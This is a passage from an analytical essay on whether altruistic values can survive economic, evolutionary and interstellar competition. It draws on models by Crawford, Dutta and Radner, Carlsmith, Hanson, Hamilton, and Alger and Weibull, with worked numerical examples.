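The altruists' share of the population peaks at just over 20%, a little after step 8, and then declines. Their own growth never slows, but the fanatics' growth pulls the population's average growth past 1.5, and from then on the altruists grow more slowly than average. Someone who saw only the first five steps would have thought the altruists were winning.

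In the simpler case without fanatics, Crawford's claim that altruists who start at 1% with a 10% annual growth advantage reach 5% within 7 years seems wrong. In his equation, the ratio of altruists to others grows by a factor of e^0.1 each year, so rising from 1/99 to 5/95 takes ln(99/19)/0.1, or about 16.5 years. After 7 years altruists would be only about 2% of the population, and they would need an advantage of about 24% to reach 5% by then. His figures for a 50% advantage, 10% of the population within 5 years and 60% within 10, do fit the equation. The error overstates how quickly altruists spread but doesn't affect his conclusion that fanatics eventually win.

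The victory depends on rates of spread staying constant. Crawford thinks it equally unlikely that a fanatical group will spread faster than altruists forever and that altruists will always outpace every fanatical group. Movements with a simple, emotionally gripping creed can recruit very quickly in times of fear and upheaval, and he cites Nazism and Maoism as examples. But he grants that altruists may reason better and compromise more easily, and that impartial concern for everyone has a natural appeal in peaceful times.

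In another of his examples, altruists start with 5% and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns growing quickly, so that at any time one spreads at 2 and the other nine at 0.8. Although one fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, the altruists come to outnumber the fanatics, because each fanatical group averages only (2 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.92 over a full cycle. So a movement that grows quickly and then collapses is less of a threat than a less dramatic one that keeps its members.

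Nobody has measured any of these rates. Crawford calls them highly intractable to estimate once each person is weighted by her influence. Blume and Easley are sceptical of using the equation for markets in which traders learn from each other. They call it a simple special case at best, and suspect that economists choose it because game theorists have long used it. The fanatics model is best read as a counterexample. It shows that patience could win without altruism winning, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

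Crawford also questions whether people who care about the future will do the most to shape it. Careful altruists are more sensitive to the stakes, more aware that they can't foresee the results of drastic action, and less sure that they would still endorse their present values after further thought. They therefore hesitate to take extreme or irreversible steps, such as permanently fixing one set of values. A short-sighted person may change the distant future without meaning to. Crawford suggests Donald Trump as an example, because his decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement could have had long-term effects even if he was thinking only of the near term.

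This objection is weak against the patient saver, because saving is usually cautious and leaves her free to change her mind. It is stronger where one bold act can decide a contest, because an altruist who is still deliberating when someone else seizes power gains nothing from a century of compound interest.

### Gambles that altruists should accept

Altruists may also differ from egoists in how they treat risk. A second house means less to its owner than the first, so an egoist has good reason not to stake the first on a coin toss, even at favourable odds. But a charity's second million malaria nets may protect about as many children as its first million. If every unit of resources does the same amount of good, an altruist should seek the highest expected amount of resources, regardless of how widely the possible outcomes vary.

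A bettor can make an even-money bet for 20 rounds, with a 60% chance of winning each one. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth is multiplied by 1.2 per round. She could instead stake 20% of her wealth each time.

| Stake in each round | Expected wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38 times the start | 0 | about 1 in 27,000 |
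| 20% | 2.2 times the start | 1.5 times the start | certain |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is general. The average of 38 comes entirely from one history in 27,000, in which she wins every round and ends with more than a million times her starting money. An investor with logarithmic utility would choose the 20% stake. If she bets 60% of her money on winning and 40% on losing, in line with the odds, the two positions partly cancel and leave a net stake of 20%.

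An altruist can know that a gamble will almost certainly ruin her and still think it worth taking, because the rare success would do so much good. She is an exception to the argument that anyone who plans far ahead will make sure of surviving first. So is a system that wants as many copies of itself as possible, if it values the millionth copy as much as the first.

Blume and Easley's theorem about complete markets doesn't apply to the altruist in the example, who values her last dollar no more than any other. They find that attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives, but they assume that each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, and that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Investors like that never risk everything. Blume and Easley also discuss a model by Bradford DeLong and colleagues in which misinformed traders earn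 higher expected returns than rational ones by taking on extra risk, and point out that expected returns do not determine survival.

A finite world limits how far such a gambler can go, because she can't win more than other people own. If she starts with 1% of all wealth, six wins in a row bring her to 64%. The chance of six wins is about 4.7%, so her expected share triples to 3%, but she ends up with nothing in about 95 cases out of 100. In most cases, the altruists who remain will be those who refused to gamble. If altruists were more willing than egoists to stake everything, selection would usually reduce altruism, even though altruists lost their influence by gambling rather than by being kind.

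Pooling can remove the problem. Suppose a thousand altruists start with equal sums, and each can make her own bet on the same terms, with independent results. If each keeps staking all her own money for 20 rounds, there is less than a 4% chance that any of them has money left. If they instead pool their winnings after every round and divide them equally before the next, about 600 win each time and the total grows by a factor close to 1.2. After 20 rounds it has almost certainly grown to between 25 and 55 times its original size. A single large fund can do the same by spreading its money over a thousand independent bets in each round. Staking everything is then no longer reckless, because no single result matters much.

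Pooling works only if the bets are independent, each bet is small relative to the pool, and the winners share. Many large risks aren't independent, since a war or a financial crash can make every bet lose at once. Others can't be divided into small bets, such as a bet on which of two rival states will prevail. Sharing is easier for altruists who agree about what is good, because they don't mind which of them holds the money. Egoists need an enforceable contract to share, and altruists who disagree about what is good may need one too.

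### Why firms that maximise profit may not last

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model to test Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that markets select for the pursuit of profit, and reached the opposite conclusion. Friedman argued that firms which behave as though they maximise their returns will prosper and gain resources to expand, while others will lose them. Many economists would expect the same. If they are right, a firm that puts any other aim ahead of profit will eventually fail.

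In their model a firm has a stock of capital. Random earnings raise or lower it, and the owner decides how much to withdraw. The firm fails when the stock reaches zero. Profit means the total the owner can expect to withdraw over the firm's life, with later payments discounted at the rate of interest. More capital protects the firm against a run of losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Beyond some ceiling, a dollar is worth more to the owner outside the firm than inside it. She therefore maximises profit by withdrawing nothing while the stock is below the ceiling and withdrawing only the excess when it is above.

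As a result, the stock never rises above the ceiling. However high the ceiling is, a run of losses long enough to use up the whole stock is always possible, and eventually one happens. Dutta and Radner prove that the profit-maximising firm is practically certain to fail, and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

A firm that lets its reserves grow can last for ever. If it earns *m* a year on average, with a variance of *s*, withdraws a constant *w* that is less than *m*, and starts with a stock of *y*, its chance of never failing is

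1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

In another illustrative case, a foundation has $100 million and earns $10 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If it gives away $5 million every year, it has a 92% chance of surviving for ever, compared with 99.3% if it gives away nothing and 39% if it gives away $9 million. Giving therefore lowers the foundation's chance of survival, but it can help people every year and still outlast an owner who wants the greatest possible profit. Withdrawing nothing maximises the chance of survival, which suits an organisation that values its own existence, but it helps nobody.

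Dutta and Radner argue that a firm can attract investors without maximising profit, because some firms are more productive than others. An unusually productive firm can pay investors the going rate and still keep some earnings. If new firms arrive in every period and a few of them do this, the survivors among them grow in number while each generation of profit-maximisers eventually fails. After a long time, practically none of the firms still in business will be profit-maximisers.

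The conclusion fails if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and in unlimited numbers, because no investor would then put money into anything less profitable. Dutta and Radner think real firms plainly can't be copied this way, and in their model the conclusion holds if copying takes even a short time. They leave takeovers for later work. A firm that holds a lot of cash is an attractive takeover target, and the threat of a bid could force it to pay out more than its managers would like.

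Large firms can also survive by hurting their competitors. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that when firms have some power over prices, one may deliberately give up profit, which lowers its own chance of survival but harms its profit-maximising competitors even more. Because selection depends on relative success, this spiteful firm can outlast them. An altruistic firm could use the same tactic if it were willing to do that much damage to its rivals' workers and customers.

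## What competitive disadvantages could altruistic values carry?

The simplest disadvantage of altruism is that helping people now leaves less to reinvest. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups start with equal resources and could both grow at 5% a year, but one gives away enough to slow its growth to 4%. After 100 years the giving group holds 28% of their combined resources, and after 500 years it holds less than 1%. Its own resources still grow fiftyfold in the first century, and it gives away about twelve times what it started with. The lost share matters most when the two groups compete for something with a fixed supply, such as land or political office.

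Help can have lasting benefits, since a child who survives malaria may grow up to earn a living and support others. But those benefits rarely return to the donor, and they don't increase the influence of altruism unless the people she helps share her values. This disadvantage affects altruists who care about people alive today. Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid it by waiting, but even altruists who are willing to wait would face other disadvantages.

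### Costs that waiting does not remove

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several competitive disadvantages of altruistic values in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He sets aside whether AI systems will do what people want and whether human workers can compete with machines. Human values could keep their influence even after human labour had lost its market value, just as parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at guarding themselves. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still lose if every side could hire equally good labour, or in other words, where the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

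Altruists may be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie, cheat or steal while their rivals are willing to. This handicaps only those who accept rules against such methods. An altruist who judges acts only by their results could break these rules whenever the results were good enough, and some egoists follow rules too, such as a ruler who keeps to a code of honour.

Altruists who judge actions by their results are still at a disadvantage if the winning strategy itself hurts people. If the fastest-growing economy depended on exploitation or tyranny, any altruist would have to weigh the harm to others, whereas an egoist could ignore it. Carlsmith does not claim that tyranny wins, but he points out that confidence in the competitive strength of liberal societies rests on about a century of evidence, which covers few of the possible political systems. A patient altruist might also decide that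 influence over the next million years outweighs a century of exploitation. She would then keep pace with the egoists by behaving as they do, and her altruism would not help the people living in that century.

Altruists who care about biological humans need to maintain a place with air, food and mild temperatures, which an enemy can threaten. A rival that consists of software with backups on many planets has fewer weak points. An egoist who wants his own body or family to survive has the same disadvantage as these altruists, while an altruist who cares about minds of every kind might be able to house them in something sturdier.

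Preventing value drift also takes resources, which a system indifferent to its successors' aims can keep. In the Price equation, the cost of prevention appears in the selection term and the benefit in the transmission term. Suppose a foundation spends 1% of its resources in each generation on checking that its successors share its aims, and the checks work perfectly. It ends up with as much to devote to others as a foundation that spends nothing on checks and loses 1% of its altruism in each generation. Checking is therefore clearly worthwhile when the percentage of drift it prevents is larger than the percentage of resources it uses. Anyone with a lasting aim faces this choice, including the founder of a dynasty.

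Values also spread by persuasion, and Carlsmith suggests that some may be easier to spread than others. There is no obvious reason this should always favour selfishness. Someone whose final aim is their own comfort can pay people to serve it or trick them into doing so, but will struggle to make them want it for its own sake. Altruists can persuade others to share their aim completely. Nationalists and fanatics can too, so they are more dangerous rivals to altruists than selfish people are when values spread by persuasion.

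Finally, Carlsmith shares Crawford's worry that hesitation is a disadvantage, and that agents who don't stop to think may win even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a rush to launch space probes, which would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first. The size of the penalty depends on where the race starts. Suppose the altruists think for a thousand years before they set out. If their rivals live around another star and each group expands into the space on its own side, the altruists lose a strip less than a thousand light-years deep along the border. But if both leave the same planet for the same galaxies at the same speed, the rivals arrive first everywhere.

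The table sorts these costs by who has to bear them. Few of them fall on altruists alone.

| Possible disadvantage | Altruists who bear it | Others who bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping instead of reinvesting | Those who care about people alive now | Egoists who spend on present comfort |
| Rivals that value growth itself | All who ever mean to stop growing and spend | Anyone with an aim beyond growth |
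| Moral limits on means | Those who accept such limits | Egoists with a code of conduct |
| Winning strategies that cause harm | All, though some would accept the harm | Egoists whom the harm would reach |
| Vulnerable dependants | Those who protect particular beings | Egoists with bodies or families to protect |
| Preventing value drift | All who care what successors do | Dynasts, nationalists, anyone with a lasting aim |
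| Persuasion | Unclear | Unclear |
| Time spent on reflection | Those unsure what is good | Egoists unsure what they want |

When an audience member raised a related point, Carlsmith acknowledged that he can nearly always find a rival without a particular handicap, since he can choose any rival he likes. It would be surprising if good values could match every possible competitor, and a disadvantage against one of them matters only if competition is likely to produce it.

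### Rivals with whom no bargain is possible

Carlsmith worries most about locusts, which want to grow and consume for its own sake. He distinguishes this threat from a more familiar one, in which competition leaves everybody worse off than they need to be. Two countries may each build an arsenal because the other is building one, although both would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Both countries have a reason to negotiate because they want the race to end, but locusts have no wish to end it.

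In a hypothetical race for 100 galaxies, two colonisers can each reach 50. If only one burns 40% of the resources in every galaxy as fuel, it reaches 90. If both do, they still reach 50 each.

| | Altruists reach | Altruists have left | Rivals reach | Rivals have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rivals burn | 10 | 10 | 90 | 54 |
| Only the altruists burn | 90 | 54 | 10 | 10 |
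| Both burn | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Suppose the rivals want to turn galaxies into paper clips, a stock example of a pointless goal, and so care about the resources they have left. Each side is tempted to burn, because burning alone would leave it with 54 galaxies' worth of resources instead of 50. But both would prefer a treaty that leaves them with 50 each to a race that leaves them with 30. Locusts care about how many galaxies they reach, and they gain nothing from a treaty against burning because they reach 50 whether both sides burn or neither does. The altruists then have to burn too, since they would have only 10 galaxies' worth of resources if they didn't. They end up with 30, which is 20 fewer than they could have had against the makers of paper clips.

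Carlsmith's conclusion that coordination cannot solve the problem of locusts seems right for agreements to stop burning but too strong for agreements to divide territory. In the example, the altruists could offer the locusts 60 galaxies without a race and keep 40 unburnt, and both sides would do better than if they fought. The locusts would still have to respect the border, and Hanson explained in an email discussion in March 1998 why this is difficult to enforce. Colonisers at the frontier already travel as fast as they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch one that has got ahead grow roughly exponentially with its lead.

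Carlsmith admits that he chose the locusts to make the problem hard, since they value for its own sake what everyone else would agree to give up. He takes some comfort from this, because real competition may never produce such agents. But he also sees how it could lead towards them gradually. An agent that starts to value power or growth a little for its own sake may gain a small edge over one that values them only as means, and its successors may gain a little more.

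### What selection does at a frontier

Hanson's model of interstellar colonisation describes how such a slope might work without anyone setting out to create locusts. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. He ignores differences in what it costs to defend one. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

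G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the journey. Colonists at the leading edge choose how far their seeds fly, *x*, and how much time passes between generations, T, so as to

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Their average speed is x/T. If colonies at the front could regularly found more than one successor each, some would give up a little of that growth to leave earlier or fly further, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no colony has any growth left to give up. So at a stable front, exactly one seed from each oasis survives on average, however many the colony launches.

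That means even a little generosity reduces a lineage's expected numbers at the front. Suppose, again for illustration, that each colony can launch a million seeds and one in a million survives. A colony that keeps a tenth of its resources for its inhabitants launches 900,000 and founds 0.9 colonies on average. If its descendants do the same, their expected number at the front falls to 35% of the original after ten generations and to about 0.5% after fifty.

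In Hanson's model, selection favours colonists who would wait any length of time for an investment to pay off, provided the returns kept up with the moving frontier, but who would discount returns that fell behind it. Christiano expects selection to favour people who care what the world will be like in a thousand years, but Hanson's colonists care about the part of it at the frontier.

Hanson expects colonists who fall behind the frontier to hurry to catch up if they keep their ancestors' preferences. They would not relax, as an altruist might hope, or stay to build a stable civilisation. The Eudaimonians avoid this only if every generation of colonies along the way preserves their instruction to stop, which is harder with Hanson's short hops than with long-range settlement.

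Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a rush may not be interested in resources that take a long time to exploit, such as much of a star's light. A second, slower wave with different preferences could follow and live on what the first left behind. Altruists would be well suited to that role, but they would occupy less space. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a wave that starts from the same place and moves at 79% of the first wave's speed fills only about half as much space in the same time. Hanson says these slower waves are perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. He also leaves out property rights and other coordination among colonies, and any further change in the preferences of those who fall behind.

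### Does concern about suffering slow a coloniser down?

Expansion may suit some altruistic values better than others. Jim Buhler argues that races to colonise space select for values that favour expansion, which puts concern about suffering at a disadvantage. The Effective Altruism Forum summarises this idea in its entry *Upside-focused Colonist Curse*. Powerful civilisations would then tend to be ones that care little about the suffering they might cause.

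An altruist who wants to create happy lives has a reason to settle an empty galaxy, but one who mainly wants to prevent suffering does not, because the galaxy contains no suffering and settling it could only introduce a risk of it. If the minds that run a probe or build a colony can suffer, a coloniser who cares about them has to test for suffering and sometimes choose a slower design. She may also hesitate to found colonies light-years away that she cannot supervise.

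On the strategy-stealing argument, someone who wants to prevent suffering should still join the race, because she has a strong reason to reach a galaxy before people who would fill it with misery. This answers the point about empty galaxies as long as careless rivals exist. It is a weaker answer to the point about slower designs, because using minds that suffer in order to win would cause some of the harm she is racing to prevent. The size of the handicap matters more than its existence, and nobody has estimated it. According to the forum entry, it is unclear whether the effect would be significant compared with other forces. If minds that suffer turn out to be no faster or cheaper than minds that don't, she gives up nothing by avoiding them.

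The effect of a handicap also depends on the number of contests. Factions within one civilisation can compete over many generations, so even a small handicap could eliminate those that worry about suffering. Civilisations from different stars might meet only a few times. If each had permanently fixed its values before expanding, selection among them could act only through those rare contests.

If Buhler is right, average altruism could hold steady while its content changed. Altruists who want to multiply happy lives might gain the share that altruists who want to prevent suffering lost. An altruism score that counts both groups as 1 would stay the same, even though the shift would make a difference to the people affected.

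Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that selection among civilisations favours the less aggressive. They reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so only those least inclined to conquer the galaxy would last long enough to settle it. Hanson regards such arguments as intuition and prefers an explicit model, but his model begins after a civilisation has survived its own weapons, so it cannot refute their claim about which ones survive. The effects of other pressures are just as uncertain. A civilisation that leaves its neighbours alone might avoid ruinous wars and so spread further than a greedy one, and a civilisation that visibly remakes whole star systems might draw attacks. Humans know of only one technological civilisation, and it has not left its own solar system, so any confident forecast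 of which kind would dominate goes well beyond the evidence.

### Can altruists defend what they hold?

The harm locusts could do depends heavily on whether a coloniser can easily hold what it reaches first. A defender is helped by the distances Shulman mentioned and can draw on the resources of a whole star system. But a giant solar collector cannot dodge, and a small object moving close to the speed of light carries enormous energy. If attack is easier than defence, the altruists could not end the resulting arms race by treaty, because the locusts would be happy to keep building weapons.

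A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier than offence, and so expects that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith finds it remarkable how often people tell him they are confident about this aspect of space warfare.

The step from 80% to 20% works if the altruists lose nothing when defence is easier and everything when it is not. But cheap defence protects the locusts' territory as well. If the locusts reach a share *s* of all resources first and produce nothing of value with it, the expected loss is

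0.8s + 0.2

This comes to 28% if locusts reach a tenth of the resources and 60% if they reach half. The commenter's figure therefore fits a world in which locusts start out rare and stay rare. The commenter also accepts that serious precautions would be necessary if attack were easier, or while people remain unsure whether it is.

Another danger, raised in a comment on the talk, does not depend on holding territory. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, it could collapse into a more stable one, a process called vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger it deliberately, a group with a tiny share of resources could destroy everyone. Altruists could copy the method, but it would not serve their goals because nobody would be left to help.

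Despite the label, Carlsmith is not sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so they would probably need to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Those minds might not enjoy their lives, however, and Carlsmith still thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly.

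### Ethical firms in competitive markets

Scruples can cost a firm money in a competitive market. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition would spread anyway. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, which people buy more of as their incomes rise. Suppose a factory owner would rather not employ children, but a rival employs them, cuts its costs and lowers its prices. The first owner has to match those prices, so his income falls and he becomes less willing to give up profit to avoid child labor. If the market is competitive enough, he has to hire children or close.

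The owner can disapprove of child labour as much as before and still be able to afford less of what he approves of. Shleifer also does not assume that child labour always does harm, since some children in poor countries would be malnourished if they did not work.

In his account of corruption, a firm that bribes a customs officer to charge less than the full tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither party has any reason to report the bribe. Bribes for permits that a firm is entitled to anyway raise its costs, so competition between firms does not spread them, but competition between officials can. In countries where senior officials auction off government posts, the candidates who expect to collect the most in bribes win, and honest people cannot afford the job. This is selection in the strict sense, because the auction decides who holds power and nobody's conduct has to change.

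Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim that fiercer competition makes suppliers behave worse. Their suppliers care about the consequences of what they do in proportion to how much they sell. In a simple version, a supplier chooses a price *p* and an ethical standard *a*. The standard costs her c(a) per unit to maintain and does good W(a) per unit, to which she gives weight α. Buyers respond to the price plus φ(a), the amount by which the standard makes the product worse for them (negative if they like it). Write P for that sum and D(P) for the number of units she sells. Her total payoff is

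[P − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] × D(P)

For any P, the best standard maximizes αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a). Demand does not appear in that expression, so tougher competition changes D, and therefore her price, but not her standard. Scruples lose her more customers when buyers have many alternatives, but each lost customer matters less because her margin is thinner, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that employing adults adds $2 to the cost of a pair of shoes, and the owner would pay up to $3 a pair to avoid employing children. She employs adults whether competition is mild or fierce. Shleifer's owner behaves differently because the amount he would pay shrinks when his income falls. The two accounts differ mainly on whether people's scruples weaken as they get poorer.

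Dewatripont and Tirole's result also holds only if prices can move freely, but prices can't fall below what a firm needs to stay in business. If competition cuts the margin of firms that employ children to less than $2 a pair, the owner in the example can't employ adults and cover her costs. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that very ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations may then have to copy the conduct of less ethical rivals, and they suggest shielding such suppliers from intense competition by for-profit firms.

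Even where the result holds, it concerns how suppliers behave, not how fast they grow. Suppose the owner sells as many shoes as a rival who employs children, at the same price, but each pair costs her $2 more to make. When the rival's margin is $10 a pair, she earns $8 and has 20% less to reinvest. When competition cuts his margin to $4, she earns $2, half as much. At $2.50, she earns 50 cents and has 80% less. Selection against her standard becomes much stronger as margins fall, even though the standard hasn't changed.

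The number of competitors in a market is a poor guide to whether competition will push firms into misconduct. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A shop with loyal customers, for example, can keep enough profit margin to cover the cost of acting on its principles.

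Despite his examples, Shleifer expects competition to promote ethical behaviour in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth. Richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both privately and through law enforcement, and their moral views tend to become less tribal. He does not rely on customers to punish bad firms, because most people want cheaper shoes and do not care who makes them. Moral pressure works best on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, which earns them from its brand name. His optimism therefore depends on some customers, voters or shareholders having income left after covering the costs of competing, as many people in rich countries do today but nobody on Hanson's frontier would.

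## When does competition favour concern for others?

An altruist loses less when part of what she gives away returns to her or goes to others who are disposed to help. Biologists have worked out when these benefits are large enough for helping to spread. Their results are about behaviour, and economists have separately studied whether competition can also favour caring about the people one helps.

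### Kin, regular partners and reputation

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton published the best-known condition in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the extra chance, compared with a random member of the population, that the relative carries the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own so that her full sister can raise three more. The gene becomes more common, because half of three is more than 1. If she did this for a first cousin, the gene would become less common, because an eighth of three is less than 1. Two exact copies of a computer program would have a relatedness of 1, so one copy helping the other would spread the program whenever b was greater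 than c. But even if a system treats its own copies generously, its values are selfish as defined here if it cares only about them.

Unrelated partners can also gain by helping each other if they expect to meet again. Suppose that in every round each can give up c to provide the other with a benefit b, and each stops for good once the other fails to help. Someone who fails to help saves c in that round but loses b − c in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, helping is the better choice when δb > c.

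Reputation can also sustain cooperation among people who meet only once. Suppose everyone helps strangers unless they know them to be cheats, and q is the chance that a stranger knows your record. A cheat receives b with probability 1 − q, while an honest person receives b and gives up c, so an honest person does better when qb > c. But both rules show only that cooperation can last once it is common, since a lone helper among cheats loses c and gets nothing back.

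### Competition between groups

Selfish members can grow faster than other members within every group, even while groups with fewer selfish members grow faster overall. Suppose two firms of equal size are each made up of departments that either share staff and information or hoard them. A hoarding department grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5p, where p is the fraction of its firm that shares. A sharing department gets the same benefit, but sharing lowers its growth factor by 0.1.

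| | Sharing departments | Hoarding departments | Fraction that shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Firm A, after | 104 | 28 | 79% |
| Firm B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Firm B, after | 20 | 88 | 19% |
| Both firms, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both firms, after | 124 | 116 | 52% |

The hoarders become a larger share of both firms, yet sharing becomes more common overall because firm A grows by 32% and firm B by only 8%. If the same rules apply in every period, though, sharing peaks at about 59% after eight periods and falls back to 50% after 17. It then heads towards zero, because firm A by then accounts for nearly all of the total and the hoarders' share of it is still rising.

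Competition between groups preserves cooperation only if new groups keep forming from like-minded members, or if groups remove the advantage of being selfish inside them. Many biologists doubt that such groups form often enough in nature, because animals that move between groups make the groups more alike. Firms have more control over both conditions, because they can choose whom they hire, audit their departments and promote managers who share.

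The same conflict appears one level up, where firms are the members and an industry or region is the group. A factory that pollutes a river gains an advantage over its neighbours, even if regions with clean rivers attract more business. Cooperation within a group can also harm people outside it. A firm's departments may share everything they know to overcharge customers more effectively, and an army needs strong loyalty among its soldiers to fight effectively.

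### Can others see what an agent values?

To study values rather than conduct, economists use models in which people's preferences determine their actions, their actions determine their material payoffs, and the preferences of those with high payoffs spread. The satisfaction someone gets from caring about others doesn't count as a material payoff, so her values spread only if they make her richer or leave her with more successors.

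For example, a lender can give $10 to a steward, who turns it into $30. A fair steward wants the lender to do well too and returns $15, but a selfish one keeps everything. If lenders can see what stewards value, only fair stewards get loans, and fairness spreads. If lenders can't, a selfish steward earns $30 from each loan and a fair one $15, so selfishness spreads until fewer than two thirds of stewards are fair. Lenders then get back less than $10 per loan on average, so they stop lending. Some fair stewards remain, but without loans they behave no differently from selfish ones.

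This fits the general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007). A stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences, and if they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could get a higher material payoff by changing only their own behaviour. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had already argued in 2001 that hidden preferences tend to favour people who care only about their own material payoffs.

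In the example, fairness can survive even when lenders can read only a few stewards. Suppose they can read one in ten. While fewer than two thirds of stewards are fair, lenders lend only to those they can see are fair, so only fair stewards earn anything and fairness becomes more common. Above two thirds, lenders also trust stewards they can't read, and selfish stewards gain again. The share of fair stewards therefore settles at about two thirds. If lenders could read more than half of all stewards, selfishness would die out. The pessimists whom Christiano opposes say that altruism survives only because it is hard to fake. They are right about why fairness survives in this example, but it survives even when fakes succeed nine times out of ten.

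Visibility can reward unpleasant values too. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) find that in almost every game, a player benefits from some departure from maximising their actual payoffs, because it changes how opponents behave. That departure might be spite or a love of size as well as kindness. They therefore dispute the common view that evolution leaves only people who maximise their actual payoffs.

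Suppose two firms can produce at no cost, and the price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If both want profit, each makes 4 units and earns $16. Suppose instead that one of them visibly values size so much that it will make 6 units whatever happens. The other does best by making only 3, so the price is $3. The firm that wants size then earns $18, more than it would have earned by pursuing profit, and its rival earns $9. If the rival had not known about the firm's values and had made 4 units, the firm would have earned only $12. Visibly valuing expansion for its own sake is therefore an advantage in some markets, just as visibly valuing fairness is in lending.

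Software may be easier to read than people. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which players built on large language models (LLMs) submit programs that receive each other's code before acting. The researchers started a population with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising objectives, and the agents converged on approximate program equilibria, in which neither side can do better by submitting different code. Code shows what a program will do, but not necessarily what its author wants. A selfish player can submit a program that cooperates with every program that would cooperate in return, and others have good reason to trust it. Both selfish and altruistic players therefore benefit from making binding promises when their code is readable.

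### When like meets like

Concern for others can also spread when nobody can see it, provided that people with similar values tend to meet. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that the preferences that would survive as private information combine self-interest with morality. A purely self-interested person maximises her own payoff, while a purely moral person does whatever would give the best payoff if everybody did the same.

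A number κ between 0 and 1, the degree of morality, says where someone lies between the two. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) explains it in terms of an imagined scenario: she chooses as though each other person would, with probability κ, switch to her choice. Suppose that giving costs her c and yields b to a partner who faces the same choice. In her scenario, giving costs her c and brings her an extra b with probability κ. She therefore gives when

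κb > c

In Alger and Weibull's result, the stable κ equals the index of assortativity. For two-person meetings, this is roughly how much more likely people with rare values are than everyone else to meet someone with those values. If the index is 0.4, a rare giver among people who never give receives b in 40% of her meetings. When giving costs her 1 and provides 3 to the recipient, she gains 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 on average, while the others get almost nothing. When it provides only 2, she loses 0.2. Someone with κ = 0.4 gives in the first case but not in the second. A less moral person would miss some opportunities that bring a gain on average, and a more moral one would accept some that bring a loss. Among siblings who inherit their values, the index is about 1/2, which gives Hamilton's rule again.

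*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if people meet at random, the index is zero and only self-interest is stable. It also suggests expecting less morality in markets than in business partnerships if market partners are less alike than business partners. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) adds that, with enough sorting, evolution selects cooperative behaviour in symmetric social dilemmas, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each would gain by not cooperating.

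Altruistic organisations can do some of this sorting deliberately. A foundation can fund only charities that share its aims, and a charity can offer low pay that attracts only committed staff. Participants in an anonymous auction can't sort this way. But sorting relies on cues such as family, shared history or professed beliefs, and selfish people can profess beliefs as easily as anyone else. If enough of them get in, the index falls, and so does the degree of morality that selection supports.

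The moral person in this theory also differs from an altruist. She considers what would happen if others acted as she does, while an altruist considers how much good her own action will do. In the giving game, she would behave exactly like an altruist who values a dollar to her partner at κ dollars to herself. But in a town where everyone already litters, she may carry her wrapper home even if one more would hurt nobody, while an altruist would have no reason to do so.

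### Does cooperation produce caring?

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition could create values that humans would recognise. He was responding to the worry, popularised by Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, that competition among vast numbers of AI systems would strip away every value that did not help them reproduce. He pointed out that human values came from harsh competition. A group that cooperates is stronger than its members would be alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps people punish cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice. He thinks societies of AI systems might reach similar solutions.

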